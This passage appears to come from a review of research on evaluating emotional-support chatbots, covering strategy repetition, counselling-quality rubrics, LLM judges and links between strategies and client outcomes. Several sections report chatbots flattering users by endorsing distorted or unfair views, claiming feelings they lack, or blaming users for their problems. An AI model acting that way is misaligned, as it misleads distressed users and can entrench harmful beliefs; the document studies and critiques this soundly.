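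The results over time follow one group of users talking to GPT-4.1, so they avoid the problem of comparing different platforms. The chance of a follow-up question fell by about 8 points a week when users expressed internal distress, and by about 6 points a week when the distress had an outside cause, such as a bereavement or a difficult boss. GPT-4.1 also became more likely to respond to internal distress with a boundary, pushback or a referral. Most of the overall growth in that category came from boundaries and referrals, and very little came from pushback.

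Changes in the users don't seem to explain this, since the mix of message types stayed much the same from week to week. A separate analysis using simple counts confirmed the decline in questions for distress with an outside cause, but the decline it found for internal distress wasn't statistically significant.

GPT-4.1 had access to earlier sessions, so it may have needed fewer questions by the fourth week, as would a friend who had already heard about a user's difficult boss. To tell whether the decline was a fault, researchers would need to check whether the chatbot's replies contained fewer questions only about problems users had already described or about new ones too.

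### Is variety good in itself?

Readers don't seem to mind the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues had 500 people rate the empathy of replies from the first study from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20, and the paid writers' replies averaged 3.71. In *HEART*, human raters compared models' replies with people's. They preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties.

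These ratings don't show that readers liked the replies because of the template, since the models and the people also differed in fluency, tone and probably many other ways. A better test would compare each writer's replies that match the template with those that don't. The paid writers would suit this test, since 40% of their replies matched.

But variety is useful only when it comes from responding to different situations. A chatbot that picked its strategies at random would score almost perfectly for evenness, but would sometimes respond to news of a death with practical suggestions. *HEART* provides a little evidence for this from 20 conversations that the researchers rewrote to make the user angry, sceptical or resistant to help. Human writers were more likely to acknowledge the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to continue with reassurance and problem-solving. The best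 models did better than the average person on the ordinary conversations, but only equally well on these.

The ratings also come from people who saw a few replies to different users' problems. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening has far more opportunity to notice a formula. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, therefore measured how often a strategy used in one turn appeared again in the supporter's next turn. This happened 50% to 56% of the time for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, but only 27% for human supporters.

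A common automatic measure of similarity in meaning did not detect the difference, scoring consecutive turns nearly the same for people (0.87) and models (0.86). Two replies can differ in content and still follow the same pattern of sympathy, advice and information.

Frequency explains part of the higher repetition. A chatbot that gives advice in 80% of its turns will repeat advice in the next turn 80% of the time even if each choice is independent of the last, and the models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns. To account for this, Zhan and colleagues also calculated how often a strategy appeared when the previous turn had not contained it. For people, this rate was fairly close to the repetition rate, but for the models the two were far apart, so frequency alone does not explain the models' repetition.

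The difference could still partly reflect the users, because some may ask for advice much more often than others. The model and human conversations came from different collections, and all three models are old. A comparison in which people and current chatbots talk to similar users would be more convincing.

Zhan and colleagues found that the more the chatbot repeated strategies, the less willing users were to talk to it again, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). The repetition may have put them off. Alternatively, users with stubborn problems may have kept raising the same difficulty, received similar replies each time and left dissatisfied.

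The researchers then trained two small language models to vary their strategies. During training, a program compared the share of each strategy in the new reply with its share in the chatbot's previous reply:

novelty = sum over all strategies of new share × log(new share ÷ previous share)

The program first adds 0.1 to every count, because the formula doesn't work with shares of zero. Suppose the previous reply had one sentence of validation and one of advice. A new reply with the same two strategies has a novelty of 0. If the new reply has one sentence of validation and one question, its novelty is about 0.8. If both strategies are new, its novelty is about 1.6.

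Rewarding novelty alone would encourage a model to change strategy for no reason, so the training also rewarded empathy. After training with the best version of this method, the larger model repeated strategies 26.3% less. Empathy scores for the two models, as judged by another language model, rose by an average of 25.3%. The reward for empathy must explain some of that increase. But this version also did better on both measures than one trained for empathy alone, so the models didn't have to become less empathic to become more varied.

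The test used recorded conversations, so the user couldn't react to the new replies. The novelty reward also ignores what the user has said. If someone mentions their father's death in one message and their brother's death in the next, the reward scores a model higher for switching to another strategy than for offering validation again. Only the separate empathy reward can correct this.

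## Judging whether a strategy suits the moment and is done well

Suppose a user writes: "Mum died on Sunday. She'd been coughing since spring and I never made her see a doctor. I'm a terrible daughter." Here are two possible replies:

- "It makes sense that you keep going back over it. But all you knew in the spring was that she had a cough."
- "It makes sense that you're upset. But at least you'll have your weekends back."

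An annotator would give both replies the same two labels, validation and reframing. The first reply answers the user's guilt with a fact from her message. The second ignores the guilt and presents her mother's death as a gain in free time, which would probably hurt her. To tell the replies apart, researchers also have to judge how well each one uses the strategies.

Raters can judge whether a strategy suits the moment and whether the chatbot carries it out well, and the two judgments may differ. For example, detailed advice on arranging a funeral might be excellent but come too early for the user, while a reflection might come at the right time but misidentify what the user feels.

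### Adding quality ratings to counts

MITI, the manual that measures how closely a counsellor follows motivational interviewing, combines counts with ratings. Annotators count the counsellor's reflections, questions and behaviours such as affirming or confronting the client. They also give two overall scores from 1 to 5. The technical score covers how well the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change, and the relational score covers empathy and partnership. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, used these thresholds:

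| Measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 |
| Share of reflections that are complex | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |

If a counsellor asks 8 questions and makes 20 reflections, 12 of them complex, then 60% of the reflections are complex and there are 2.5 reflections per question. Both figures count as good. They would be the same if half of the complex reflections were wrong about what the client meant, so the overall scores have to account for those errors.

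Jha and colleagues had three language models write their own versions of an addiction psychiatrist's lines in 34 recorded sessions with patients. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, which is just below the threshold for a fair rating. The models made more than 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. In a ranking that also penalised long replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

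The researchers warn that this may be an artefact of the measure. "Yeah" can be the most natural and helpful reply, but it earns no credit under MITI, while a complex reflection always counts towards competence. In one session, a patient whose father drank heavily says that he never smoked or drank before he graduated and was more into sports. The psychiatrist says "Okay." One of the models credits the patient with a "very conscious choice" to take a different direction from his father. That might be true, but he hadn't said so, and because the patients' lines were fixed, he couldn't correct the model if it was wrong.

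Having time to compose replies also seems to matter. In a separate test with 96 written conversations, a psychiatrist could take as long as she liked over each line, and the best models did only about as well as she did. She affirmed clients, sought their collaboration and stressed their freedom to choose more often than any of the ten models tested.

Good individual replies don't guarantee a good conversation. Jha and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients. It scored only 2.5 on the technical measure and 2.7 on the relational one, though its simpler prompt may partly explain the low scores.

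### Rating how well a strategy fits

A more direct approach is to show a judge the conversation and ask whether the chatbot chose the right strategy. Kim and colleagues did this for their spoken counselling model, CounselPlex, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A reply scores 4 or 5 for "strategy appropriateness" if its strategy is one of the best choices for the moment, 3 if it is reasonable but not the best, and 1 or 2 if it doesn't match what the user needs. The prompt's example of a mismatch is making a suggestion too early to someone who is venting and needs validation.

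Judging whether a strategy suits the moment can catch mistakes that labels miss. In one conversation, a user who has faced discrimination at work agrees that they feel "trapped and hopeless". CounselPlex asks about the financial impact on them and their family. Asking a question is a normal supportive strategy, and this one is on topic, but it doesn't acknowledge the feeling the user has just confirmed.

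Other verdicts are more debatable. A user who cares for elderly parents says that with more help they could finally have time for their own interests. CounselPlex's reply is a request to commit to a weekly schedule for the parents and hobbies. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because it returns to the burden of caring instead of following the user's hopeful shift. But the dataset's own reply, which they use as the reference, also returns to the burden, with a question about how it feels to spend so much time and energy on the parents.

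Even the reference replies scored low. The human replies in ESConv averaged 2.66 and ChatGPT's replies in ESCoT averaged 3.30, while CounselPlex scored 2.38 and 2.69 on the two datasets. ChatGPT's replies may have scored higher than the human ones because they used better strategies, or because GPT-4.1 gives higher scores to the writing style of a related model.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4.1 rated fit separately from warmth. On ESConv, average strategy and empathy scores differed by at most 0.04 for the human replies and for all four models tested. Average coherence scores, which measure how directly a reply responds to the user's last message, were 0.13 to 0.46 higher than strategy scores. Individual replies may still have received different scores for strategy and empathy, so a team using this method should compare the two scores for each reply.

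When Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the four models came out in the same order. This makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't show that counsellors would agree with either judge.

### Describing how each strategy goes wrong

A single fit score doesn't show what was wrong with a reply. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe specific faults for several of the abilities they test in *CompanionBench*. They had 28 language models each talk to 500 simulated users in English and in Chinese. Three of these models also scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on each of ten abilities.

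One ability is "calibrated challenge", which is close to reframing done well. The chatbot should acknowledge the feeling, then tentatively offer another view in the user's own language. The table illustrates the benchmark's three grades of failure, from least to most serious, using the example of the bereaved daughter.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | "You're catastrophising. You should tell yourself that nobody could have known." |
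| Correct but cold | "Most coughs clear up without treatment, so waiting was a reasonable decision." |
| Sycophantic | "You're right, a good daughter would have made her go." |

A labelling scheme with an endorsement category would identify the last reply. The first two would count as reframing, like the good reply at the start of this section, so only a quality rating can distinguish them from that reply.

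*CompanionBench* also has a rule for when a reply should challenge the user. It applies when the user condemns themselves as a whole, as in "I'm a terrible daughter", and either the statement is clearly distorted or the user is asking the chatbot to agree with a distorted view. It doesn't apply in a crisis, when staying with the user and directing them to help comes first. When the rule applies, a reply that only validates can get at most partial credit, even for validation. Otherwise, validation is the default.

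The rule makes timing explicit, but it covers only users' beliefs about themselves. A user who wrongly thinks a colleague is plotting against them doesn't meet the first condition, so the benchmark wouldn't score a chatbot on whether it challenged that belief.

The faults listed for validation include comparisons ("at least you still have your dad"), silver linings offered too early, and generalisations ("everyone your age is like this"). Telling people that others feel the same way can also earn a high score, as long as it doesn't ignore what is particular about their situation. "Many people replay those months after losing a parent" might reassure the daughter, but "Everyone loses a parent eventually" would make her loss sound trivial.

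Even the best models scored relatively poorly on calibrated challenge. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell whether people would do better. When the judges scored the same conversations again, the ranking of models was less stable for challenge than for most other abilities. After the researchers adjusted for overall ability, the simulated users tended to disclose less about themselves to models that were better at challenging. This could mean that challenging is risky, but the researchers had trained the simulated users to withdraw when they felt judged or rushed.

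Each simulated user came with a hidden description of what they wanted, such as advice or company. The judges could read it, but anyone judging a real conversation has to infer what the user wants from their messages.

Almajed and ALdayel focus on cheerful replies that go wrong and sort them into three overlapping types. A dismissive reply implies that the user is overreacting, as in "Stop overthinking" to someone overwhelmed by homework. A minimising reply plays down the problem or gives generic advice, such as telling someone with burnout that everybody goes through it and that they should drink more water. An unrealistic reply promises too much, for example by telling someone who has failed a test three times that believing in themselves will make everything "magically work out".

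Most annotators would label the last reply as reassurance, but the label wouldn't show that the promise was absurd. The same reassurance can be reasonable in one conversation and unrealistic in another. "You'll pass next time" is plausible if the user failed by one mark, but not if they have stopped studying.

The study is more useful as a guide to these faults than as a measure of how common they are. Its published percentages are inconsistent. Of people's replies to milder concerns, 56.8% are listed as minimising and 64.2% as having none of the three faults, although no reply can be in both groups. The chatbot replies also came from a version of Llama with only a billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

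In a separate comparison, annotators saw a human reply and a Llama reply to the same post, without being told which was which, and chose the one that offered more emotional relief. They chose Llama's reply in 65.8% of the milder cases. For posts about grief and stress, they chose the human reply about half the time and found that neither reply offered relief in another 21% of pairs. A style of encouragement that works for milder problems, such as dating, may therefore not help someone who is grieving.

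### A rubric for one difficult moment

Suppose the daughter rejects the good reframing and says, "No. A proper daughter would have dragged her there." Counsellors call it resistance when a client opposes or turns away from the direction the counsellor is taking. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rate the counsellor's next reply on four qualities, each of which can be absent, weak or strong. The examples here are for the daughter.

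| Quality | Absent | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | "You have to stop blaming yourself." | "You have a clear idea of what you owed her." |
| Emotional resonance | "Guilt is a recognised stage of grief." | "You miss her, and the guilt won't leave you alone." |
| Stance alignment | "But you couldn't have known." | "Looking after her properly mattered a lot to you." |
| Conversational orientation | "Let's move on to the funeral." | "What do you wish you'd said to her in the spring?" |

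"But you couldn't have known" makes nearly the same point as the good reply at the start. It scores badly here because she has just rejected that point, and repeating it turns the conversation into an argument. A scheme that labels each reply separately would label this one a reframing or a contradiction and miss the repetition.

Annotators could confuse stance alignment with agreement. In one example, a client says they would feel better if their mother behaved like a normal person. "Maybe it's just her way" gets the lowest grade because it seems to defend the mother. The highest grade goes to a reply that includes "She sees things in ways you can't accept", followed by a question about what hurts most. The quoted statement acknowledges the client's frustration without calling the mother abnormal. An annotator who confused alignment with agreement might also give the highest grade to a reply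 that called her abnormal.

Li and colleagues applied the rubric to 3,836 replies by human counsellors on Chinese counselling platforms. Annotators agreed well (kappa 0.74 to 0.77). Only 7% of the replies showed strong emotional resonance, and 41% did nothing to move the conversation in a useful direction, so a chatbot that handles resistance badly may not be doing worse than human counsellors.

General language models did not apply the rubric well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had F1 scores of 0.42 to 0.59, while a much smaller model trained on the annotators' ratings and explanations scored 0.77 to 0.81. Newer models would probably do better, but a team should still check a model's judgments against expert ratings before relying on them to assess whether a strategy suits a difficult moment.

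The researchers also used the trained model to help 43 novice counsellors revise their replies. Those who received its feedback improved more than those who revised without it. However, the same model scored the revisions, so some of the improvement may only reflect that the counsellors had learned which replies it scores highly.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi and colleagues designed their study to separate comforting a user from agreeing with them. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts, half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max then checked the replies for nine behaviours.

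Suppose someone writes, "Priya hasn't answered me for three days. She's obviously dropping me, and it's a horrible way to treat a friend." The table gives an example of each behaviour.

| Group | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "It makes sense that you feel hurt." |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment (calming) | "You don't have to settle this tonight." |
| Soothe | Esteem support | "You're a loyal friend." |
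| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | "She may be having a difficult week." |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | "When people are anxious, silence often feels like rejection." |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | "Taking three days to reply isn't wrong." |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | "She's clearly pulling away from you." |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | "That's a horrible way to treat you." |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | "I'm furious on your behalf." |

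The groups reflect which behaviours tended to occur together in GPT-5.6's replies. Endorse was almost unrelated to Soothe (a correlation of 0.04), so how comforting a reply is gives almost no indication of whether it takes the user's side. Reframe is broader than reframing as defined earlier, because it includes general information and plain contradiction. Only cognitive reappraisal closely matches that definition.

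#### Presence, then severity

The judge first decides whether each behaviour is present. An absent behaviour scores 0, and a present one scores from 1 to 4 for severity. A group's score is the average of its three behaviour scores. For example, a reply with appraisal endorsement at 3, moral concordance at 2 and no emotional amplification gets (3 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.67 for Endorse.

Averaging can hide a serious case. A reply that states as certain fact that Priya never cared about the user, but does nothing else in the group, scores (4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.33. This is lower than the score for the reply with two milder endorsements, though the reply could do more damage. Researchers looking for dangerous replies should check the individual grades too.

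The lowest grade is also confusing. For several behaviours, grade 1 is described as the behaviour being absent, but the judge should already have given an absent behaviour 0. The judge counts emotional validation as present if the reply refers to the user's emotional state, and the example reply for grade 1 tells the user that they're "probably overreacting a bit", which most people would call the opposite of validation. The percentage of replies in which validation is "present" could therefore include some that dismiss the user's feelings, though GPT-5.6 probably wrote few of those.

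#### Friend and therapist prompts

Each Soothe behaviour appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, each Reframe behaviour in 68% to 85%, and each Endorse behaviour in 19% to 40%. The next table shows how much the two prompts changed the scores, in standard deviations, compared with no special instructions.

| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

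The friend and therapist prompts both made GPT-5.6 more soothing. The friend prompt also made it endorse more and reframe slightly less, and the therapist prompt had the opposite effect on both. The changes in Reframe and Endorse are small, but differences between the posts can't explain them because every post received all three replies. The changes went in the same direction in an earlier test with GPT-5.3. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the gap in Endorse between the friend and therapist replies grew to 0.43, and the gap in Soothe was no longer reliable.

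The extra endorsement came mostly from calm agreement. Friend replies contained appraisal endorsement 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies and moral concordance 7 points more often, but showed no reliable difference in emotional amplification. A developer who searched only for angry or dramatic language would miss most of the increase.

GPT-5.6 also endorsed more in response to venting than to requests for advice, and the gap between the friend and therapist roles was wider for venting. A user who vents to a chatbot acting as a friend is therefore especially likely to be told they are right. These results cover only first replies, so we don't know whether the pattern grows or fades as a conversation continues.

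#### What experts and laypeople noticed

Weighted kappa between the two experts, both annotators with clinical training, was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. Each language model's agreement with the average of the experts' ratings was between 0.63 and 0.72 for all three groups. For Endorse, the models agreed with this average more than the experts agreed with each other. The models weren't necessarily better judges, though, because an average is steadier than one person's ratings.

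Chi and colleagues then showed 94 US adults one post each with its three replies, and took the majority view on whether each behaviour was present. The lay raters caught 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had identified (60%). When both experts said an Endorse behaviour was absent, the lay raters agreed 86% of the time.

The count included only cases that both experts had noticed, so the lay raters probably missed even more of the borderline ones. But they also caught only 67% of the confirmed Reframe behaviours. With 30 cases of endorsement, the difference between 60% and 67% could easily be chance, so the results don't show that endorsement is uniquely hard to see.

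The raters found the replies about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.73 with no special instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues rightly conclude that helpfulness ratings can hide differences in endorsement. The similar ratings don't show that people are indifferent to whether a chatbot agrees with them.

Suppose appraisal endorsement raised a reply's helpfulness rating by a whole point. If friend replies contained it 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies, as in the full set, their average rating would rise by only 0.13. The actual gap was about 0.10, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat any gap under 0.50 as equivalence. The raters could therefore have strongly favoured endorsement without these averages showing it. Comparing replies with and without endorsement would be a better test.

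### When endorsement is right

The main worry about endorsement is that it can entrench a mistaken view. If Priya has been ill, a chatbot that treats her silence as rejection could encourage the user to send an angry message or end the friendship. Chi and colleagues compare this to co-rumination, in which friends support each other but keep returning to the same grievance and stay upset. They didn't measure how users felt or acted afterwards, so the risk is plausible but the study didn't demonstrate it.

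But refusing to take a side can also be harmful. Someone whose employer has withheld their wages for two months may need to hear that this is wrong, especially if the employer has persuaded them that they are being difficult. A reply such as "There may be another way to look at it" would add to that pressure. Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can support a user who has been treated unfairly, and that tentative agreement can build trust without ruling out other explanations.

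For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues worked for 18 months with seven peer counsellors and three licensed psychologists, who examined language models prompted to act as counsellors. The resulting list of 15 ethical violations includes both reinforcing users' harmful beliefs and wrongly suggesting that users cause their own problems. One peer counsellor reported that a model had described the counsellor's own actions as "a contributing factor to my mental health issues". The work with the peer counsellors ended in October 2024, so the study provides little evidence of how often current chatbots do either.

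A blanket rule against endorsement would therefore be too crude. *CompanionBench* comes close to such a rule. It treats passing judgment on a third party in a relationship conflict as a serious fault and lists no exceptions. Read literally, this would penalise a chatbot for telling a user that their partner was wrong to read the user's private messages.

The distinction between moral concordance and appraisal endorsement is more useful. A chatbot that says "Your employer was wrong to keep your wages" is judging an act the user described, though it could be mistaken if the user left something out. If it says "He did it because he despises you", it is asserting a motive that neither it nor the user can observe, which is a guess even if everything in the user's message is true. A judge can check whether the endorsed claim follows from what the user reported, and whether the chatbot sounds more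 certain than that evidence allows. By this standard, the 13-point difference in appraisal endorsement between friend and therapist replies is more worrying than the 7-point difference in moral concordance.

### Clinicians or users?

The case for letting clinicians set the standard is that users may not recognise poor support. A peer counsellor in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues said that the model still made quite a few mistakes, "but I am knowledgeable enough to redirect it". Most people who bring a problem to a chatbot don't have that training, and distress makes it harder to notice that a comforting reply has confirmed their worst fear.

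Clinicians also notice what a reply leaves out. In one simulated session, a user felt that they were a burden and that their father wished they had never been born. The model called this "a very significant pain" and a heavy burden to bear. It presented the father's wish as the user's feeling, not as a fact, so by the definition used here it reflected the belief without endorsing it. All three psychologists still objected because the model had dwelt on the belief without challenging it. Labels can't capture this kind of fault because they record only the strategies a reply contains.

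But clinicians don't always agree. The two experts in the study by Chi and colleagues often disagreed about endorsement, and a third might have sided with either. Clinicians also can't know whether a reflection is accurate, because only the daughter knows whether she feels guilty or is mostly angry with her mother for refusing to see a doctor.

Users also know more about the values a reply should respect. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a user from the Global South who was distressed because looking after themselves conflicted with their family's values. The model offered a reframing based on independence and personal boundaries. Someone with different values might have found this reframing liberating, but this user was worried about their role in the family.

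It therefore makes sense to ask the two groups different questions. Users can say whether they felt understood, felt their values were respected and got the kind of help they wanted. Clinicians can say whether the reply reinforced a dangerous belief or missed a sign of crisis. If the clinicians disagree, researchers should report the disagreement instead of treating the average as the correct answer. Researchers also shouldn't combine users' and clinicians' ratings into one score, because high ratings from users could cancel out a clinician's warning.

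### Do counselling norms fit a chatbot?

Some counselling norms are specific to one treatment. For example, MITI's target of two reflections per question is meant for motivational interviewing, so a chatbot that misses it hasn't necessarily given poor support.

Other norms may need to be stricter for a chatbot. A therapist can say "I understand" or mention their own sleepless nights to build a connection. The practitioners who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues considered such phrases deceptive when a language model uses them, because the model has no experience to base them on. One peer counsellor objected even to a model using "makes sense", which would rule out both replies at the start of this section. That seems too strict, since "it makes sense that you keep going back over it" can be read as a statement about the user's situation. It is easier to defend than "I know how you feel",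 which implies that the chatbot has feelings.

The norms of friendship don't fully apply to a chatbot either. A close friend who says "She's always treated you like this" may have known Priya for years and seen how she behaves. A therapist may not have met her, but can ask about her over several sessions before taking a view. A chatbot often has only a few sentences from one side of a quarrel, so it has good reason to be careful about other people's motives, even if nobody expects it to act as a therapist.

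## Testing whether labelled strategies go with people being helped

A clinician who approves of a reply is predicting that it will help the user, and that prediction may be wrong. To test it, researchers need to label the replies and separately measure how people felt.

Suppose a client in a text counselling session describes their debts, then writes, "I did ring the bank today. They've frozen the interest." The counsellor answers, "That took courage," and the client seems calmer from then on. The call to the bank may explain both the affirmation and the fall in distress. If many sessions go like this, affirmation will correlate with relief even if it has no effect.

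A strategy can also work without correlating with improvement. Suppose one client needs 5 reflections to feel understood and another needs 15, and a good counsellor gives each the right number. Both clients improve equally, so the number of reflections does not correlate with improvement, even though both would have done worse without the reflections.

Whether researchers need to show that a strategy causes improvement depends on what they want to use it for. If they only want a sign of which sessions went well, affirmation and improvement just need to go together reliably in that kind of conversation. If they want to tell developers that a chatbot should affirm its users more, they need evidence that extra affirmations cause improvement. Affirmation can also stop being a useful sign once developers aim for it, because a chatbot can praise every user whatever they write, whereas a counsellor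 who praises a client for ringing the bank has usually been paying attention.

### Affirmation in Japanese counselling sessions

Inaba looked for such links in KokoroChat, a collection of 6,589 hour-long text sessions in Japanese, role-played by professional counsellors and trainees. After each session, whoever played the client rated it on 20 items, for a maximum of 100 points.

Gemini gave each counsellor utterance one of 11 labels and graded the client's distress throughout the session from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Inaba calculated the change in distress by subtracting the average for the first half of the session from the average for the second half. The ratings and the distress grades broadly agreed. On average, distress fell by 0.20 in the best-rated third of sessions and rose by 0.14 in the worst-rated third.

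The table shows how often counsellors used the main strategies in those two groups, and how each strategy's share correlated with the change in distress across all sessions. A negative correlation means that distress tended to fall more in sessions with more of the strategy.

| Strategy | Best-rated third | Worst-rated third | Correlation with change in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 9.9% | 6.5% | −0.20 |
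| Suggestion | 7.6% | 6.3% | −0.13 |
| Reflection | 20.4% | 18.4% | 0.02 |
| Open questions | 19.1% | 23.3% | 0.08 |
| Closed questions | 10.2% | 14.1% | 0.13 |

Affirmation had the strongest correlation with relief, but it was weak (−0.20) and accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how sessions ranked on this measure. Reflection was slightly more common in the best-rated sessions but had almost no correlation with the change in distress. After Inaba adjusted for distress in the first half, more reflection went with slightly less relief.

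Inaba suggests that affirmation may matter in text counselling because it expresses acceptance and validation to clients who can't see the counsellor's face. But Inaba's scheme counts validation as reflection, which had almost no correlation with relief. The results support praising a client's strengths and efforts, but not validating their feelings.

The published counts work out to 15.4 questions per session in both the best-rated and the worse-rated groups. Questions were a smaller share of counsellors' messages in the best-rated sessions because counsellors wrote more messages there (53 per session compared with 41). This difference in share is therefore weak evidence for Inaba's suggestion that counsellors in the worse-rated sessions may have relied too much on gathering information.

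The difference in affirmation doesn't disappear in the same way. Counsellors affirmed the client 5.2 times per session in the best-rated third and 2.7 times in the worst-rated third. These counts may be a little high because Gemini labelled each part separately when a counsellor sent one remark in several parts.

Another problem is that Gemini both labelled the strategies and graded the client's distress. Its input for grading distress included the counsellor's messages, so warm praise might have led it to grade the client's next message as calmer. But affirmation also went with higher session ratings, which came from people.

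### Did the affirmations come first?

In the example about debts, the counsellor praised the client after hearing good news. Inaba checked whether this kind of sequence could explain the results. Affirmation early in the session already correlated with relief (−0.10) and with the client's rating (0.13). Counsellors were also more likely to praise clients in greater distress than clients who had cheered up. Each extra point of distress raised the odds of an affirmation in the counsellor's next turn by 7% to 11%, depending on the method of analysis.

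These checks make it unlikely that the whole correlation comes from counsellors praising clients who already felt better. But affirmation late in the session had the strongest link with relief, as we would expect if some of the praise followed improvement. The checks also can't rule out that some clients arrived with more to praise. Someone who has already rung the bank might mention it in the first five minutes, receive an affirmation, and feel better by the end whatever the counsellor said.

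Inaba compared sessions by the same counsellor and found that those with more affirmation still tended to go better, which suggests that the link isn't only due to better counsellors affirming more. The effect was modest. Raising affirmation's share by 3.5 percentage points, the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated thirds, would go with a client rating about 3 points higher out of 100 and distress 0.04 lower on the scale from 0 to 3.

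A counsellor's general skill therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern. But the same counsellor may get on better with one client than another, and may affirm more when a session is going well. Inaba also notes that the study didn't measure timing, empathy or rapport, and that Gemini labelled some neighbouring strategies as affirmation. So the paper describes affirmation as a marker of better sessions, not as their cause.

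### A weaker result in ESConv

To test whether the pattern carried over to ESConv, Inaba trained a simple statistical model to tell the best-rated Japanese sessions from the worst-rated ones by their shares of affirmation, reflection, questions, suggestions and "other". Inaba then used the model to score the ESConv conversations. Those with higher scores tended to show a larger fall in the intensity of the user's emotion, but the correlation was only −0.07, so the scores accounted for about half a percent of the variation.

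That correlation is for all five shares together, so it does not measure the effect of affirmation alone. Affirmation had the largest weight in the model (0.54), but questions had a negative weight nearly as large (−0.42).

Such a link may also be hard to find in ESConv. Liu and colleagues mostly kept conversations in which the user's emotion had become less intense, which left less variation to predict, and the labels record what supporters intended. The result is consistent with a small benefit from affirmation in English peer support, but on its own it would be poor evidence for one.

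### Reflection in human therapy

Reflection has done no better in research on real therapy. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 43 samples totalling 2,710 clients. The average correlation between reflection and signs of benefit was 0.02 within sessions, 0.01 just after sessions and 0.03 after therapy. An older review of 14 studies found no association in eight, a negative association in five and a positive association in one.

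When a study reported only that a result wasn't significant, Elliott and colleagues entered it as exactly zero, which may pull the average slightly towards zero. But they also found signs of bias in the opposite direction and think their estimate may be too high. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. One explanation they offer is that a therapist who guesses more is more likely to be wrong.

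Earlier meta-analyses had found a much stronger correlation, 0.28, between therapists' empathy and how clients fared. Both results can hold because Elliott and colleagues counted a reflection whenever a therapist tried to convey understanding, however clumsily, while empathy ratings depend on how well the therapist understood.

They illustrate the difference with a client they call Paula. In one session, she describes standing up for herself and worries about overdoing it. The therapist sums up the balance Paula is trying to find, and Paula readily agrees. In another session, the therapist guesses wrongly at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula says nothing, sighs, pauses for almost nine seconds and then says "no". An annotator would label both remarks as reflections.

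Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to watch for such signals and correct themselves. A text chatbot would not receive the sigh or any explanation for the pause, so it may need to ask more often whether it has understood.

#### Different therapists or different clients

An average across studies can also hide differences between therapists. In *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues studied 610 clients and 48 therapists at a US university counselling centre. A program transcribed 2,974 sessions and labelled the therapists' statements. Clients of therapists who reflected more than other therapists had slightly milder symptoms at the end of treatment. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more reflections did no better than the rest.

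One explanation is that therapists reflected more or less depending on what each client needed, as in the example with 5 and 15 reflections. Another is that therapists who reflect a lot are also better at something else. The program may also have missed a weak effect, since it transcribed about 30% of the words incorrectly and was only moderately accurate at recognising reflections (an F1 of 0.61).

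As with reflections, Zhang and colleagues found better results for therapists who asked more open questions. In Inaba's data, a higher share of open questions went with less relief. The settings differ in so many ways that neither result refutes the other, but a developer who used one of them to set a target for open questions could easily choose a target that the other links to worse outcomes.

Unlike earlier meta-analyses, this study found no association between the program's empathy scores and clients' improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that those meta-analyses relied mainly on clients' own impressions of their therapists. Clients who are getting better may judge their therapist more kindly, which would raise the correlation. The program's scores also varied little between clients, which would make an association harder to detect.

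### What clients do next

Counting the strategies used in a whole session doesn't show what the client was responding to. Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by looking at the client's next message. Li, Ma and colleagues did this in *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (2023), using 520 text sessions between professional counsellors and real clients in China.

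They sorted the counsellors' strategies into supporting ones, such as restating, reflecting and affirming, and challenging ones, such as offering a new interpretation or inviting the client to think of new actions. After challenging strategies, 4.77% of clients' reactions were negative, compared with 2.87% after supporting ones. The most common negative reaction was to defend the original view. Clients tended to give lower ratings to sessions with a larger share of negative reactions (a correlation of −0.21).

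Clients were also more likely to respond to a challenge by "extending", which includes reflecting on themselves in a new way. Extending had the strongest link with high ratings of any positive reaction, so the earlier figures alone don't show that counsellors should challenge less. A chatbot that avoided every challenge would upset fewer users but might also prompt less self-reflection.

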